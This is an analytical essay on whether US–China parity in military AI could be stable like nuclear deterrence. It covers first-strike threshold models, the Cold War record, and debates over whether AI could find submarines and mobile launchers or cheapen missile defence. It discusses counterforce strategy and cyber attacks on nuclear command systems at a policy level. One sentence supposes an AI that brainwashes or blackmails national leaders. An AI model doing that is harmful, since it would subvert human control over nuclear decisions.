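# Could Military AI Create a Stable US–China Balance Like Nuclear Deterrence?

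## What made nuclear parity stable

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and both militaries are adopting it to select targets, steer drones, break into networks and advise commanders. Some analysts expect one country to pull far ahead. Others expect them to stay close, and wonder whether rough equality in military AI could keep the peace between them, as many believe nuclear weapons did between the United States and the Soviet Union.

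The comparison depends on why the nuclear balance held, which strategists have debated since the 1940s. They start from deterrence, which means keeping a rival from attacking by convincing it that an attack would fail or bring it more harm than the gains are worth. Strong armies and good fortifications have always deterred attacks by making them likely to fail, while nuclear weapons deter mainly by threatening severe harm in return.

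### Hurting without winning

Thomas Schelling's 1966 chapter *The Diplomacy of Violence* argues that nuclear weapons changed the order of events in war. For most of history, a country had to get past an enemy's army before it could do terrible harm to the enemy's people. In the First World War, neither side could do decisive harm to the other's civilians without first defeating or breaking through its army. Bombers in the Second World War could fly over armies, but with conventional explosives they could not settle the war in Europe by hurting civilians. With nuclear missiles, Schelling wrote, "victory is no longer a prerequisite for hurting the enemy." Winning no longer protects the winner either, so even a government sure that its forces would prevail has good reason to stay out of the war.

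Schelling also cautioned that the efficiency of nuclear weapons makes them ideal for starting a war if a surprise attack can wipe out the victim's weapons. Similarly, two gunfighters can each kill the other, but in most gunfights only the slower one dies. A secure second strike restrains an attacker. It is the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a first strike, an attack meant to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they can fire. When both sides have a secure second strike, neither gains by going first, a condition called mutual assured destruction (MAD).

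### From monopoly to mutual vulnerability

Only the United States had the bomb from 1945 until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one in Kazakhstan. British and American weather aircraft caught the radioactive debris on paper filters, according to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point. Some senior officials in Washington refused to believe the monopoly was over until they saw more evidence.

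In the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons, but the balance between them was not yet stable. Both relied mainly on bombers, which sat at airfields that an attacker could find. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), by Albert Wohlstetter of RAND, a research organisation that worked closely with the US Air Force, argued that two arsenals do not automatically cancel each other out, contrary to common belief. The journalist Richard Rovere had suggested that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the bombers stood at ten separate sites in very strong shelters, each would have about a one in a million chance of surviving the attack directed at it. To retaliate, a force had to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order, carry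 enough fuel to reach its targets, penetrate the enemy's air defences, and destroy targets that the enemy might have sheltered or evacuated. An attacker could concentrate on whichever of these was weakest. Matching the rival's number of weapons was therefore not enough, because even a large force might not survive to retaliate.

Over the next decade the United States hid and hardened its weapons. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara (1967), in *Mutual Deterrence*, listed 1,000 underground Minuteman missile launchers, 41 Polaris submarines with 656 launchers, and about 600 long-range bombers. He said that most of the submarines were hidden underwater at any time and that about 40 per cent of the bombers were on high alert. These forces provided what McNamara called "assured destruction", the ability to do unacceptable damage to an aggressor even after absorbing a surprise first strike. The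 Soviet Union put its own missiles into silos and submarines, and by the early 1970s each side could count on destroying the other after being hit.

To deter a Soviet attack, American officials settled on a capacity to kill 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, which draws on a book by two Pentagon analysts, Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith. Their office calculated that 100 one-megaton warheads, delivered in retaliation, would kill about 37 million people, or 15 per cent, and destroy 59 per cent of industry. Doubling the warheads to 200 raised the figures to only 21 and 72 per cent. McNamara had earlier set higher thresholds of 25 to 30 per cent of the population and two-thirds of industry, according to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2011). These thresholds were untestable judgements about what a Soviet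 leader would find unbearable, but the diminishing returns from extra warheads explain why a balance of this kind does not need equal arsenals.

North Korea is the extreme case. By most estimates it has a few dozen nuclear warheads, while the United States has several thousand. An American president considering disarming North Korea by force would still have to allow for some of those warheads surviving, in tunnels or on mobile launchers, and hitting Seoul, Tokyo or an American city. It is hard to think of a gain that would justify that risk. For deterrence, parity means that neither side can expect to win without unbearable losses, and a small arsenal can provide it if retaliation is assured. North Korea's leaders seem less than certain that they could retaliate. In 2022 the government announced that if an attack endangered its nuclear command system, a nuclear strike would follow "automatically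 and immediately". It would have less need to announce this if it were confident of surviving a first strike. The Modern War Institute essay interprets the statement as a possible interest in full automation.

### How much fear it takes to strike first

Even leaders who don't want war might start one if they feared that the other side was about to. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether this fear could reinforce itself, with each side more likely to attack because it thinks the other fears an attack.

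In a simple model, a leader in a crisis must either strike now or wait. If the leader strikes first, the rival retaliates with its surviving weapons and inflicts damage F on the leader's country, whether or not it had been planning to attack. Waiting leads to damage S if the rival strikes and none if it doesn't. If p is the probability that the rival will strike, the expected damage from waiting is p × S. Striking first is therefore the less damaging choice for the leader's country only when p × S is greater than F, or equivalently when p is greater than F/S.

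Suppose S is 100. If the rival's forces are well protected, a first strike spares the attacker little, so F might be 90. The threshold is then 0.9, and the leader should wait unless more than 90% sure that an attack is coming. If the rival's forces are exposed, F might be 20, which lowers the threshold to 0.2. A tense week and an ambiguous radar picture could produce that much suspicion even between two governments that both want peace.

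Daniel Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, worked out a fuller version at RAND and called the threshold the "critical risk". It reduces to F/S if peace brings no loss and a first strike does the leader's side the same harm whatever the rival intended. But Ellsberg noted that losing a limited war, losing allies or facing an uprising at home could make the absence of all-out war look much worse to a leader. If peace brings a loss L, the threshold becomes (F − L)/(S − L). With F at 20 and S at 100, an L of 10 cuts it from 0.2 to about 0.11. An L of 20 cuts it to zero, which gives the leader a reason to strike even without fearing an attack.

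The calculation also shows how a new weapon can make its owner less safe. Ellsberg's example was a proposal to place American medium-range missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. A Soviet surprise attack could destroy them on the ground, so they would add little to American retaliation and the Soviet F would hardly change. But they would make an American first strike much stronger, which would raise the Soviet S. If F stayed at 60 while S rose from 100 to 150, the Soviet threshold would fall from 0.6 to 0.4. Submarines and hardened silos have the opposite effect, because they raise the rival's F without making a surprise attack on the rival much more effective.

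*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960) uses a model to examine whether two sides' fears of attack multiply each other. Each side values peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, a simultaneous attack at 0 and being surprised at −0.5. Each also has a known chance of attacking through madness, error or accident. If that chance is 0.2 on both sides, both see that waiting is still best, and fear adds nothing to the danger. If it is 0.8 on both sides, both attack. With these values the tipping point is 0.5, and both sides attack even if only one crosses it, because the other strikes to get in first and the unreliable side, knowing this, strikes too. Players who calculate therefore face either the original risk or certain war. Fear builds gradually only when Schelling assumes that players react instead of calculating, so that fright makes each somewhat more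 likely to attack, which frightens the other.

When both sides are calculating players, a weakness on one side endangers both. Schelling concluded that a country could gain by improving its enemy's warning system at its own expense, or by visibly reducing its own ability to attack by surprise.

### Crises, arms races and the 1972 treaty

A balance has crisis stability when neither side has a strong reason to strike first during a confrontation, or, in the terms above, when both sides have a high threshold. It has arms-race stability when neither side has a strong reason to build more weapons, or build them faster, to gain or deny an advantage. "Strategic stability" often refers to both, but one can exist without the other, and a treaty that calms an arms race can make a crisis more dangerous. Schelling pointed out that worry about surprise attack can be a reason for higher limits on missiles,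 not lower ones. Suppose each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one missile on the other side. If both sides have 200, the victim of an all-out strike can expect about 100 to survive. If a treaty limits both to 20, the victim can expect about ten to survive, and a little bad luck or a few missiles hidden by the attacker could leave it with too few to retaliate effectively.

Missile defence threatened both kinds of stability. A shield too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survived a first strike, which would lower F for the side that had the shield. The other side would also build more missiles to get through it. Air Force general Glenn Kent compared the costs in a study for the Pentagon. According to his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, the Soviet Union could overwhelm any American investment in limiting damage by launching a larger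 attack, and would spend less doing so. Analysts make this comparison with the cost-exchange ratio, which is the amount one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends on a weapon.

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, signed in Moscow in May 1972, allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to defend only two areas each, at least 1,300 kilometres apart, with no more than 100 interceptors per area. A later protocol cut this to one area each. According to the official American summary, the purpose was to leave each country's retaliatory missiles able to get through the other's defences. Each side would use its own "national technical means", chiefly satellites, to check that the other complied, and both promised not to interfere with those means or deliberately hide things from them.

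The arms race continued but shifted from numbers to quality, according to Francis Gavin's *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026), a historian's critique of the concept. The United States invested heavily in the MX and Trident D-5 missiles, cruise missiles and the B-1 bomber, and in accuracy, stealth and speed, which all help in hitting the other side's forces. The Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile aimed at Western Europe. So the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty protected retaliation by keeping defences small, but did much less for arms-race stability. It is no longer in force; the United States gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001 (Atomic Archive, *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*).

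### Six conditions, and how far the Cold War met them

The logic above asks a good deal of the world. It comes to six conditions:

1. Retaliation survives. If a first strike can destroy most of the rival's forces, F collapses and a small suspicion becomes enough to act on.
2. The damage is certain and unbearable. Leaders must not be able to persuade themselves that this particular war would be cheap.
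3. Each side can count the other's forces. Otherwise both are guessing at F, and a government that guesses too low may attack when it should not.
4. The balance changes slowly. A side that expects to be much weaker in two years may prefer a preventive attack, one made now because the balance is going to worsen.
5. Leaders have time to decide. Under time pressure a false alarm can set off a pre-emptive attack, one made in the belief that the rival is about to strike.
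6. The victim can identify the attacker. A government that expects to stay anonymous does not expect to pay F.

The Cold War met the second condition best, because Hiroshima had shown everyone what a nuclear weapon does to a city. It met the sixth almost automatically, since there were only two large arsenals and a ballistic missile leaves a visible track back to its launch site. The survival of retaliatory forces was doubtful in the 1950s and fairly secure once submarines were at sea, though never complete. Even then, as Gavin stresses, the United States kept trying to escape its own vulnerability. It had promised to defend West Germany and other allies with nuclear weapons, and that promise would be hard to believe if it accepted that any nuclear war would destroy it.

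The United States and the Soviet Union became much better at counting each other's weapons. In the late 1950s many Americans believed in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but satellites showed in the early 1960s that it did not exist. Satellites are much worse at measuring missiles' accuracy than at counting silos. The balance mostly changed slowly, because missiles and submarines take years to build and the other side could usually see them being built. When the Soviet Union tried to shift the balance within weeks by sending missiles to Cuba in 1962, the two countries came very close to war.

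The nuclear record is worst on the time leaders had to decide. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine takes less. Schelling thought this speed, more than the number of dead, set nuclear weapons apart, because a catastrophic war could happen too quickly to leave much time for second thoughts or central control. Warning systems could not fully solve the problem. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling describes a system that can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane. For a given budget, reducing the chance of one error increases the chance of the other. In November 1979, someone loaded data from a training exercise into the live American warning system, and the screens showed a massive Soviet attack until officers checked with satellites and radars. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated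 that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve more missiles.

In both cases people had reasons to hold off. They did not think an attack was likely, and their side could still retaliate if they were wrong. Their restraint is what one would expect from the threshold. But these are only a few cases, and four decades without a nuclear war could be due to luck rather than a safe system. Leaders sometimes added to the danger on purpose. During the Berlin crisis of 1961 Schelling, the theorist of stability, sent President Kennedy a memo recommending that any use of nuclear weapons should aim to frighten Soviet leaders with the risk of a larger war. Paul Nitze, then a senior Pentagon official, later called this kind of signalling "a mug's game", because sooner or later one side would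 stop signalling and strike first to gain the advantage.

Gavin goes further and doubts that the military balance explains the peace. Gavin argues that historians find little evidence that accidents, surprise attacks or arms races have been main causes of modern wars. Strategists of the 1950s based their fears on misreadings of Pearl Harbor and July 1914. The superpowers settled their quarrel over Germany through a political bargain in 1963, when the United States had overwhelming nuclear superiority, and their relations deteriorated in the 1970s, after they had reached parity. This is a strong argument against giving the weapons all the credit, but the threshold still matters. F/S sets how much fear it takes to make a first strike look sensible, while politics largely determines how much fear there is. Two rivals with low thresholds can live in peace for years if neither expects an attack,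 but they are in greater danger if one of them begins to expect one.

### From warheads to AI

Military AI is a much looser category than nuclear weapons. Erica Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, compares AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology that works through other things. Lonergan sorts its military uses into intelligence collection and analysis, support for commanders' decisions, cyber operations, and weapons such as drones, possibly along with nuclear command and control (the people and machinery through which leaders order or withhold nuclear weapons). AI can also be used to design and produce weapons. Despite these differences, analysts often compare AI to nuclear weapons. Sophia Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that do so and found several reasons. Both technologies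 have civilian and military uses, both could harm whole societies, and the rivalry over AI recalls the Cold War race. The comparison also gives analysts terms for discussing questions such as whether AI could make a disarming first strike possible, and a model for new proposals such as mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals would sabotage any bid for AI dominance. Critics object that the two technologies are too different for lessons to carry over. Hatz replies that much of the comparison's value does not depend on similarity, because it is also useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI, and why.

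## Whether nuclear deterrence would hold against a large AI lead

A country that fell far behind in AI might lose markets, secrets and distant wars, but its nuclear weapons could still protect it from conquest if they could destroy any invader's cities. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, think that whether nuclear deterrence holds matters more than who wins the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. The winner won't rule the world if AGI leaves deterrence intact. But a country that could use AGI to disable another's arsenal could annex territory or demand tribute. It would have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lasting lead large enough to impose its will on every rival.

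### Why a disarming strike is so hard

The political scientist James Fearon expects nuclear deterrence to survive. Fearon makes this argument in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The chapter uses "AGI" for anything from current models to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks), so the argument does not depend on AI progress stalling. To end mutual vulnerability, a country would need either a first strike that left its rival unable to retaliate or a nearly perfect defence against nuclear attack. Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to provide either.

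A first strike has to destroy submarines, truck-mounted missiles, airborne bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles, programs and people all have to work as planned. Operators of another complex system, national air traffic control, learn from running it every day, but nobody can rehearse a disarming strike on a real enemy. If a president asked an AI for the odds of success, its estimate would be based on simulations, and Fearon doubts that anyone could tell whether it was reliable.

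The target country can also make itself unpredictable. If a commander picks a route by tossing a coin in private, an AI has no evidence of the choice until the order goes out. Decoys give an attacker more targets. If AI made the oceans transparent, governments could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where no enemy submarine could follow them. Fearon credits this suggestion to Andrew Lim.

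Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Smugglers bring huge volumes of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and a small nuclear device could travel the same way. Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence. The one exception Fearon allows is an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. It would defeat every precaution, though there might then be bigger worries than nuclear deterrence.

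Edward Geist of RAND goes further in the book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). An attacker would have to combine radar, sonar, photographs and intercepted signals into one picture of where every weapon is, a task called sensor fusion. As Fearon reports the argument, this may be computationally intractable even for a quantum computer, because information is missing and the possibilities multiply too fast. In a simplified version, several sensors each report 20 objects, and the attacker must work out which reports refer to the same object. There are about 2.4 billion billion ways to pair up just two of the lists. Good shortcuts exist for two lists, but with three or more, the time needed for the hardest cases probably grows extremely fast as objects are added, and each decoy adds an object.

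Computers routinely find good answers to problems that are intractable in this sense, even when they can't find the best one, and better AI would find better answers. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told 80,000 Hours that he was not sure about going as far as Geist. But a disarming strike that misses three launchers has still failed. AI also helps the side hiding its launchers. Steve Fetter and Jaganath Sankaran point out that generative AI could produce fake radio traffic that is hard to tell from the real thing. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (2024), they write that a country could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each authentic one.

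### Crises as auctions

Even if both sides can still retaliate, a lead in AI changes what each can do with its army and economy, but Fearon explains why it gives the leading side less leverage than one might expect. Before nuclear weapons, a conflict between great powers was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the outcome. Between nuclear powers, it is more like an auction in which the bids are risks of nuclear war, and a side losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid. If one government would accept a 5% risk of nuclear war to get its way and the other would accept only 1%, the first can outbid the second even if its army is much weaker. AI could make a country richer and better armed without making it care more about the territory in dispute.

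The US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, as Winter-Levy notes, but the United States still has limited leverage over issues that Russian leaders consider vital. However, a nuclear-armed country can lose a standoff when it has less at stake than its opponent, and most disputes are not about survival. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Americans did not care enough about Ukraine to risk a nuclear exchange. Goldstein and Salib conclude that a United States that lost the AI race could still defend its own territory but might lose the power to police the globe. So nuclear weapons may make AI parity unnecessary for national survival, but parity would still matter to allies and to small states that a stronger power wants to control.

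### How AI might make a first strike affordable

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the opposing case that a disarming strike has always been too expensive, but AI could make it cheap. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, lists six requirements for such a strike. The attacker must keep the victim from launching on warning (firing its missiles on sensor evidence before enemy warheads land), destroy the victim's submarines, mobile launchers and silos, intercept whatever survives, and overcome the taboo on using nuclear weapons. None of these is physically impossible. If AI did most of the design, engineering and paperwork, a leading country could pursue several of the necessary megaprojects at once, while a rival without comparable AI would still pay the old prices for its countermeasures.

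A longer essay by Pimpale, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, argues that a first strike would be easier as a surprise attack in peacetime. Most of a country's arsenal is then in silos, submarine ports, bomber bases and mobile-launcher garrisons, whose locations are known, and only a few submarines are at sea. The attacker would have two hard tasks, finding those submarines and destroying everything else before the victim could fire. Missiles launched on low, flat trajectories from submarines near the victim's coast could travel 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes, while Pimpale thinks leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the attack and order a response. Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to develop a working first-strike capability.

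This scenario answers part of Fearon's argument, because a strike on parked launchers needs much less sensor fusion than a hunt for dispersed ones, but it doesn't answer the point about testing. Pimpale considers coordination by far the biggest uncertainty in this part of the plan. Preparations would take months and involve several military branches, and after a single leak the victim could move its launchers onto the roads and its submarines out to sea.

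### Whether costs would fall tenfold

Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. The evidence comes from the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28–48% of their spending, overhead such as finance, legal work and business development makes up 21–22%, and the direct cost of what they sell makes up 31–51%.

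If AI did all the research and overhead work at no cost, only the direct costs would remain, and total costs would fall to between 31% and 51% of their old level, a two- to threefold reduction. A tenfold reduction would also require direct costs to fall by roughly two-thirds to four-fifths. AI could cut some direct costs, since they include engineers' time and components whose prices partly reflect suppliers' research. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. But direct costs also include materials, welding, assembly and launch operations, and Pimpale says the forecast doesn't need any progress in robotics. Weapons makers might save more than these two companies because they spend more on documentation and security clearances. A tenfold reduction is possible, but the two companies' accounts support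 a much smaller one.

Even a tenfold drop in the price of interceptors might not be enough. To explain the cost-exchange ratio, Pimpale imagines a nuclear missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million. The ratio reverses when the interceptor's price falls to $100,000, which is a hundredfold drop. After a tenfold drop the two would cost the same, and after a threefold drop the interceptor would still cost more than $3 million.

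The size of the lead matters too. Pimpale estimates the American lead at about seven months and thinks it could easily reverse. A rival seven months behind would get the same savings seven months later, long before the leader had finished building its satellites and interceptors. The plan works only if the gap grows, which Pimpale thinks could happen if AI speeds up its own development and governments stop secrets from leaking between laboratories. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, also argues that nuclear weapons would protect a lagging state only temporarily, because without a comparable AI base it could not improve its retaliatory forces fast enough. That argument concerns a lead of years and is much weaker for a lead of months.

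### Finding submarines

Submarines are the hardest part of a disarming strike, and missing one could be enough to ruin it. Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Seawater blocks radar and most light, so navies mainly search by listening. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other underwater.

Pimpale proposes searching for submarines from space. Synthetic aperture radar, which uses a satellite's motion to imitate a much larger antenna, can detect the wake of a moving submarine in some conditions. Lidar, which times the reflections of laser pulses, can detect even a stationary submarine within about 200 metres of the surface. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines the satellites found.

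Satellite radar would struggle to find missile submarines on patrol. Fetter and Sankaran explain that a shallow, fast submarine raises surface waves of 10 to 20 centimetres. A satellite might detect them by focusing on one spot, but it would have to know where to look, and its resolution is about ten times worse when it scans wide areas. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres makes no detectable surface waves, so more computing power wouldn't help radar find it. Missile submarines on patrol have every reason to go slow and deep.

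Lidar avoids this problem, but it can't see through clouds or sea ice. Pimpale replies that an attacker can wait for good weather. But the attacker would need good weather over every submarine at once, or another way to track those under cloud. The drones meant to do this would need quiet power for long journeys and would have to navigate on their own, often near the enemy's coast. Better AI would help more with navigation than with batteries. A submarine's crew could also lead a suspected follower past friendly warships or listening posts. Pimpale agrees that no single technology would be enough, but thinks a combination might work after two to four years of building.

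The Soviet Union often lost this contest during the Cold War. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States could often track Soviet missile submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the Atlantic. When longer-range missiles let the submarines stay near home, the Americans listened from ships and tapped undersea cables. An American admiral who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were" (quoted by Pimpale). Soviet leaders may not have known how exposed their submarines were. So a country's most secure weapons can become vulnerable for years through ordinary engineering and espionage, without AI.

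Even so, Winter-Levy thinks submarines will probably remain survivable. Oceans are getting noisier and submarines quieter. Navies can also jam sensors or play decoy recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain a reliable retaliatory force for at least 20 years. China and Russia also keep theirs close to home, where surface ships and underwater sensors can protect them.

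### Finding mobile launchers

AI is more of a threat to missiles on trucks. The United States has no such launchers, but China and Russia do. Intelligence agencies already collect more satellite images and signals than their analysts can read, and pictures of the launchers China parades through Beijing can be used to train an image-recognition program. Winter-Levy calls this a proven use of AI. In most public models of an attack, the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be, so shrinking the search area also reduces the number of warheads needed.

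Radar satellites have become much cheaper without AGI. Fetter and Sankaran describe a 2007 study by the US Congressional Budget Office, which found that covering a given area 75% of the time at one-metre resolution would take 88 satellites, at roughly $1 billion for each extra satellite. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds radar satellites for $5–10 million each. Each one surveys about a hundredth as much area as a satellite in the study, but hundreds or thousands of them could watch the ground continuously. A thousand at $10 million each would cost $10 billion, before launch and data processing. According to Pimpale, the American military plans to begin launching satellites in 2028 that track moving vehicles.

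The defences are also cheap. A country can hide a launcher in a tunnel made of metal mesh, which blocks radar the way the screen in a microwave oven door blocks microwaves. A layer of cloth over the mesh blocks cameras. Pimpale thinks a country could build such tunnels within months, but that an attacker might then detect exhaust fumes seeping through the mesh, so the defender would seal the tunnels or switch to electric launchers. By then the defender would have an expensive network of fixed shelters, much like the ones the United States considered for its MX missile and abandoned, and would have lost the main advantage of putting missiles on trucks.

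In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a missile launcher that looked exactly like an ordinary lorry. No satellite photograph could have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of lorries on Soviet roads. Fetter and Sankaran add that a country can save its best tricks for wartime. An algorithm that finds every launcher during peacetime exercises may not have been trained on the disguises used in a war, and there would be little time to retrain it before a nuclear attack. Lalwani and Winter-Levy expect hiders to keep their advantage if they use it. Even so, launchers are the part of China's retaliatory force most exposed to a sudden improvement in surveillance, especially if its government learns of the improvement late.

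### Silos, smaller bombs and command networks

Silos don't move, so an attacker needs accuracy and speed. Older missiles often missed by hundreds of metres and carried large warheads to compensate. Pimpale, drawing on work by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, writes that 5 kilotons is enough to destroy a hardened silo if half of the warheads land within 50 metres of it. At 10 to 15 metres, 0.3 kilotons would be enough, about a fiftieth of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. A 1986 study estimated that half-megaton explosions on American silos would kill 2.2 to 14.9 million people through fallout alone. Pimpale thinks small warheads could reduce the deaths from a whole attack to tens of thousands, which might weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

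That estimate fits isolated silos better than other targets. Bomber bases are often closer to cities, and an attacker unsure of a launcher's exact position has to use larger bombs or more of them. Fewer deaths in the victim's country would not protect the attacker's cities from retaliation, though the victim's leaders might be more willing to surrender if most of their people were still alive.

An attacker might also block the order to retaliate. The American nuclear command system consists of more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Winter-Levy considers the deepest bunkers, about 700 metres down, fairly safe from improvements in AI, because the attacker's difficulty is destroying them, not finding them. Cyber attacks are the greatest uncertainty. AI is already good at finding flaws in software, and old military software probably has many. But an intruder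 can't test an attack on the real network without risking discovery, and the defenders can use AI to find the same flaws.

Pimpale similarly concludes that an attacker could delay orders to submarines and mobile launchers but would struggle to cut off silos linked by many buried cables. Fearon points out that delay helps only if the attacker uses the time to destroy the weapons. British submarines carry a handwritten letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government is destroyed. Russia's Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, was built so that retaliation could follow even if an attack killed the country's leaders.

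### Intercepting the survivors

Today's American defences could not reliably stop even the few missiles that survived a first strike. The United States has 44 interceptors designed to protect the whole country from long-range missiles, and each has about a 55% chance of hitting a warhead, according to Pimpale. Firing four at each warhead raises the chance of stopping it to about 96%, if the misses are independent. The interceptors would then run out after 11 warheads, with a 37% chance that at least one of the 11 had got through.

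Golden Dome, the current American missile defence programme, revives a 1980s plan called Brilliant Pebbles to station interceptors in orbit. They would hit missiles just after launch, before the missiles released their warheads and decoys. Pimpale estimates that 100,000 interceptors would cost about $20 billion, half for launch and half for manufacture. For launch, Pimpale assumes that each interceptor weighs one tonne and that the price will fall to $100 per kilogram, from about $1,600 today. For manufacture, Pimpale assumes $100,000 per interceptor, but estimates from 1988 come to about $0.9–1.5 million each in today's money. At today's launch price and the 1988 manufacturing estimates, the same constellation would cost roughly $250–310 billion. Winter-Levy gives a cost of around $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might block North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

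Orbiting interceptors also have a weakness that lower prices don't remove, because they circle the Earth and only a small fraction are near any launch site at a given moment. In Pimpale's example, stopping one missile takes 10,000 interceptors, and stopping ten fired together from the same place takes 100,000. At the essay's prices, each extra missile in the salvo costs the defence $2 billion, far more than any missile costs to build. The retaliating country has to buy many missiles to be sure that one survives the first strike, which narrows this cost gap. But a submarine is well suited to exploiting the weakness, because it can fire about one missile a minute from a single spot. A constellation in orbit would also be visible for years before it was ready. Lalwani and Winter-Levy conclude that the side firing the missiles will keep its advantage over missile defence, because it can add decoys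 more cheaply than the defender can add interceptors.

### The arithmetic of 200 launchers

Suppose a country has 200 launchers, and an attack has the same independent chance of destroying each one. The chance that it destroys all of them is that probability raised to the 200th power.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | about 1 in 28,500 |
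| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.995% | 0.01 | 99% |

To be 99% sure of destroying every launcher, an attacker could leave each one only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of surviving. Missile defence makes that level of certainty easier to reach. If the strike destroys 99% of the launchers and the defence stops 90% of the remaining missiles, on average only 0.1% of the original missiles get through. With one warhead per missile, this raises the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation from 13% to 82%, which is why Pimpale emphasises cheap interceptors so heavily.

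Real failures are rarely independent, and shared failures can make the loss of every launcher much more likely than the table shows. Suppose an AI's map of the launchers has a 95% chance of being completely right and a 5% chance of being useless because the defender has found a way to fool it. On average ten launchers still survive, as in the first row of the table, but there is now a 95% chance that none survives and a 5% chance that all 200 do.

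They can also ruin a plan that looks almost perfect. If the 99.9% case also includes a 10% chance that one overlooked kind of tunnel hides 50 launchers, the chance of a clean sweep falls from 82% to 74%, and there is a one in ten chance that at least 50 launchers survive. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists whether AI becomes a single point of failure as one of three main factors in nuclear risk. The attacker can't measure the risk of this kind of failure in advance, because the only full test is the attack. Fearon's argument from untestability is therefore stronger than the argument from complexity. Better AI can make each step more reliable, but the attacker can't easily use it to rule out a hidden flaw that affects all of them.

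How many surviving enemy weapons are too many is a political judgement. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that even a few nuclear weapons landing on cities would make victory meaningless, so improving a first strike from poor to fairly good changes nothing. But American governments have long followed an approach called damage limitation, which treats losing two cities as very different from losing 20. A government that thinks this way could value an AI that finds most, but not all, of the enemy's launchers.

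### Larger arsenals and quicker launches

An AI lead could make crises more dangerous even if deterrence survived. In the crisis model, suppose AI reduced F, the damage a leader's country suffers after striking first, from 90 to 60, while S, the damage from being struck first, stayed at 100. The threshold F/S would fall from 0.9 to 0.6, so less fear of an attack would be enough to make a leader strike first. Retaliation would still be terrible enough that no calm leader would start a war. Fearon considers mutual fear in an intense crisis a more likely danger than a planned attack.

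The weaker side would want to restore its ability to retaliate, most obviously by building more launchers. If better AI raised the attacker's success rate from 95% to 99%, the country with 200 launchers in the earlier example would need 1,000 to keep an average of ten survivors. It might also have to guess at the new rate, because foreign governments can see new satellites but, as Winter-Levy notes, may not notice when software gets better at reading the images that existing satellites collect.

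China is already expanding its nuclear arsenal. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent estimate, about 600 warheads, with more in production. A month earlier, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated 620 (Choi, 2026, *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends*). The stockpile has more than doubled since 2019, and the Pentagon expects it to pass 1,000 by 2030 (Zhang, 2026, *China's Nuclear Buildup*). Zhang finds in Chinese sources that the size of the force has followed leaders' views of who their main adversary is, whereas many in Washington see a sprint towards parity with the United States. If Zhang is right, an American AI programme that seemed to threaten China's ability to retaliate would give China a reason to build more. No treaty now prevents this. New START, the last agreement limiting American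 and Russian long-range nuclear forces, has expired, and it never covered China.

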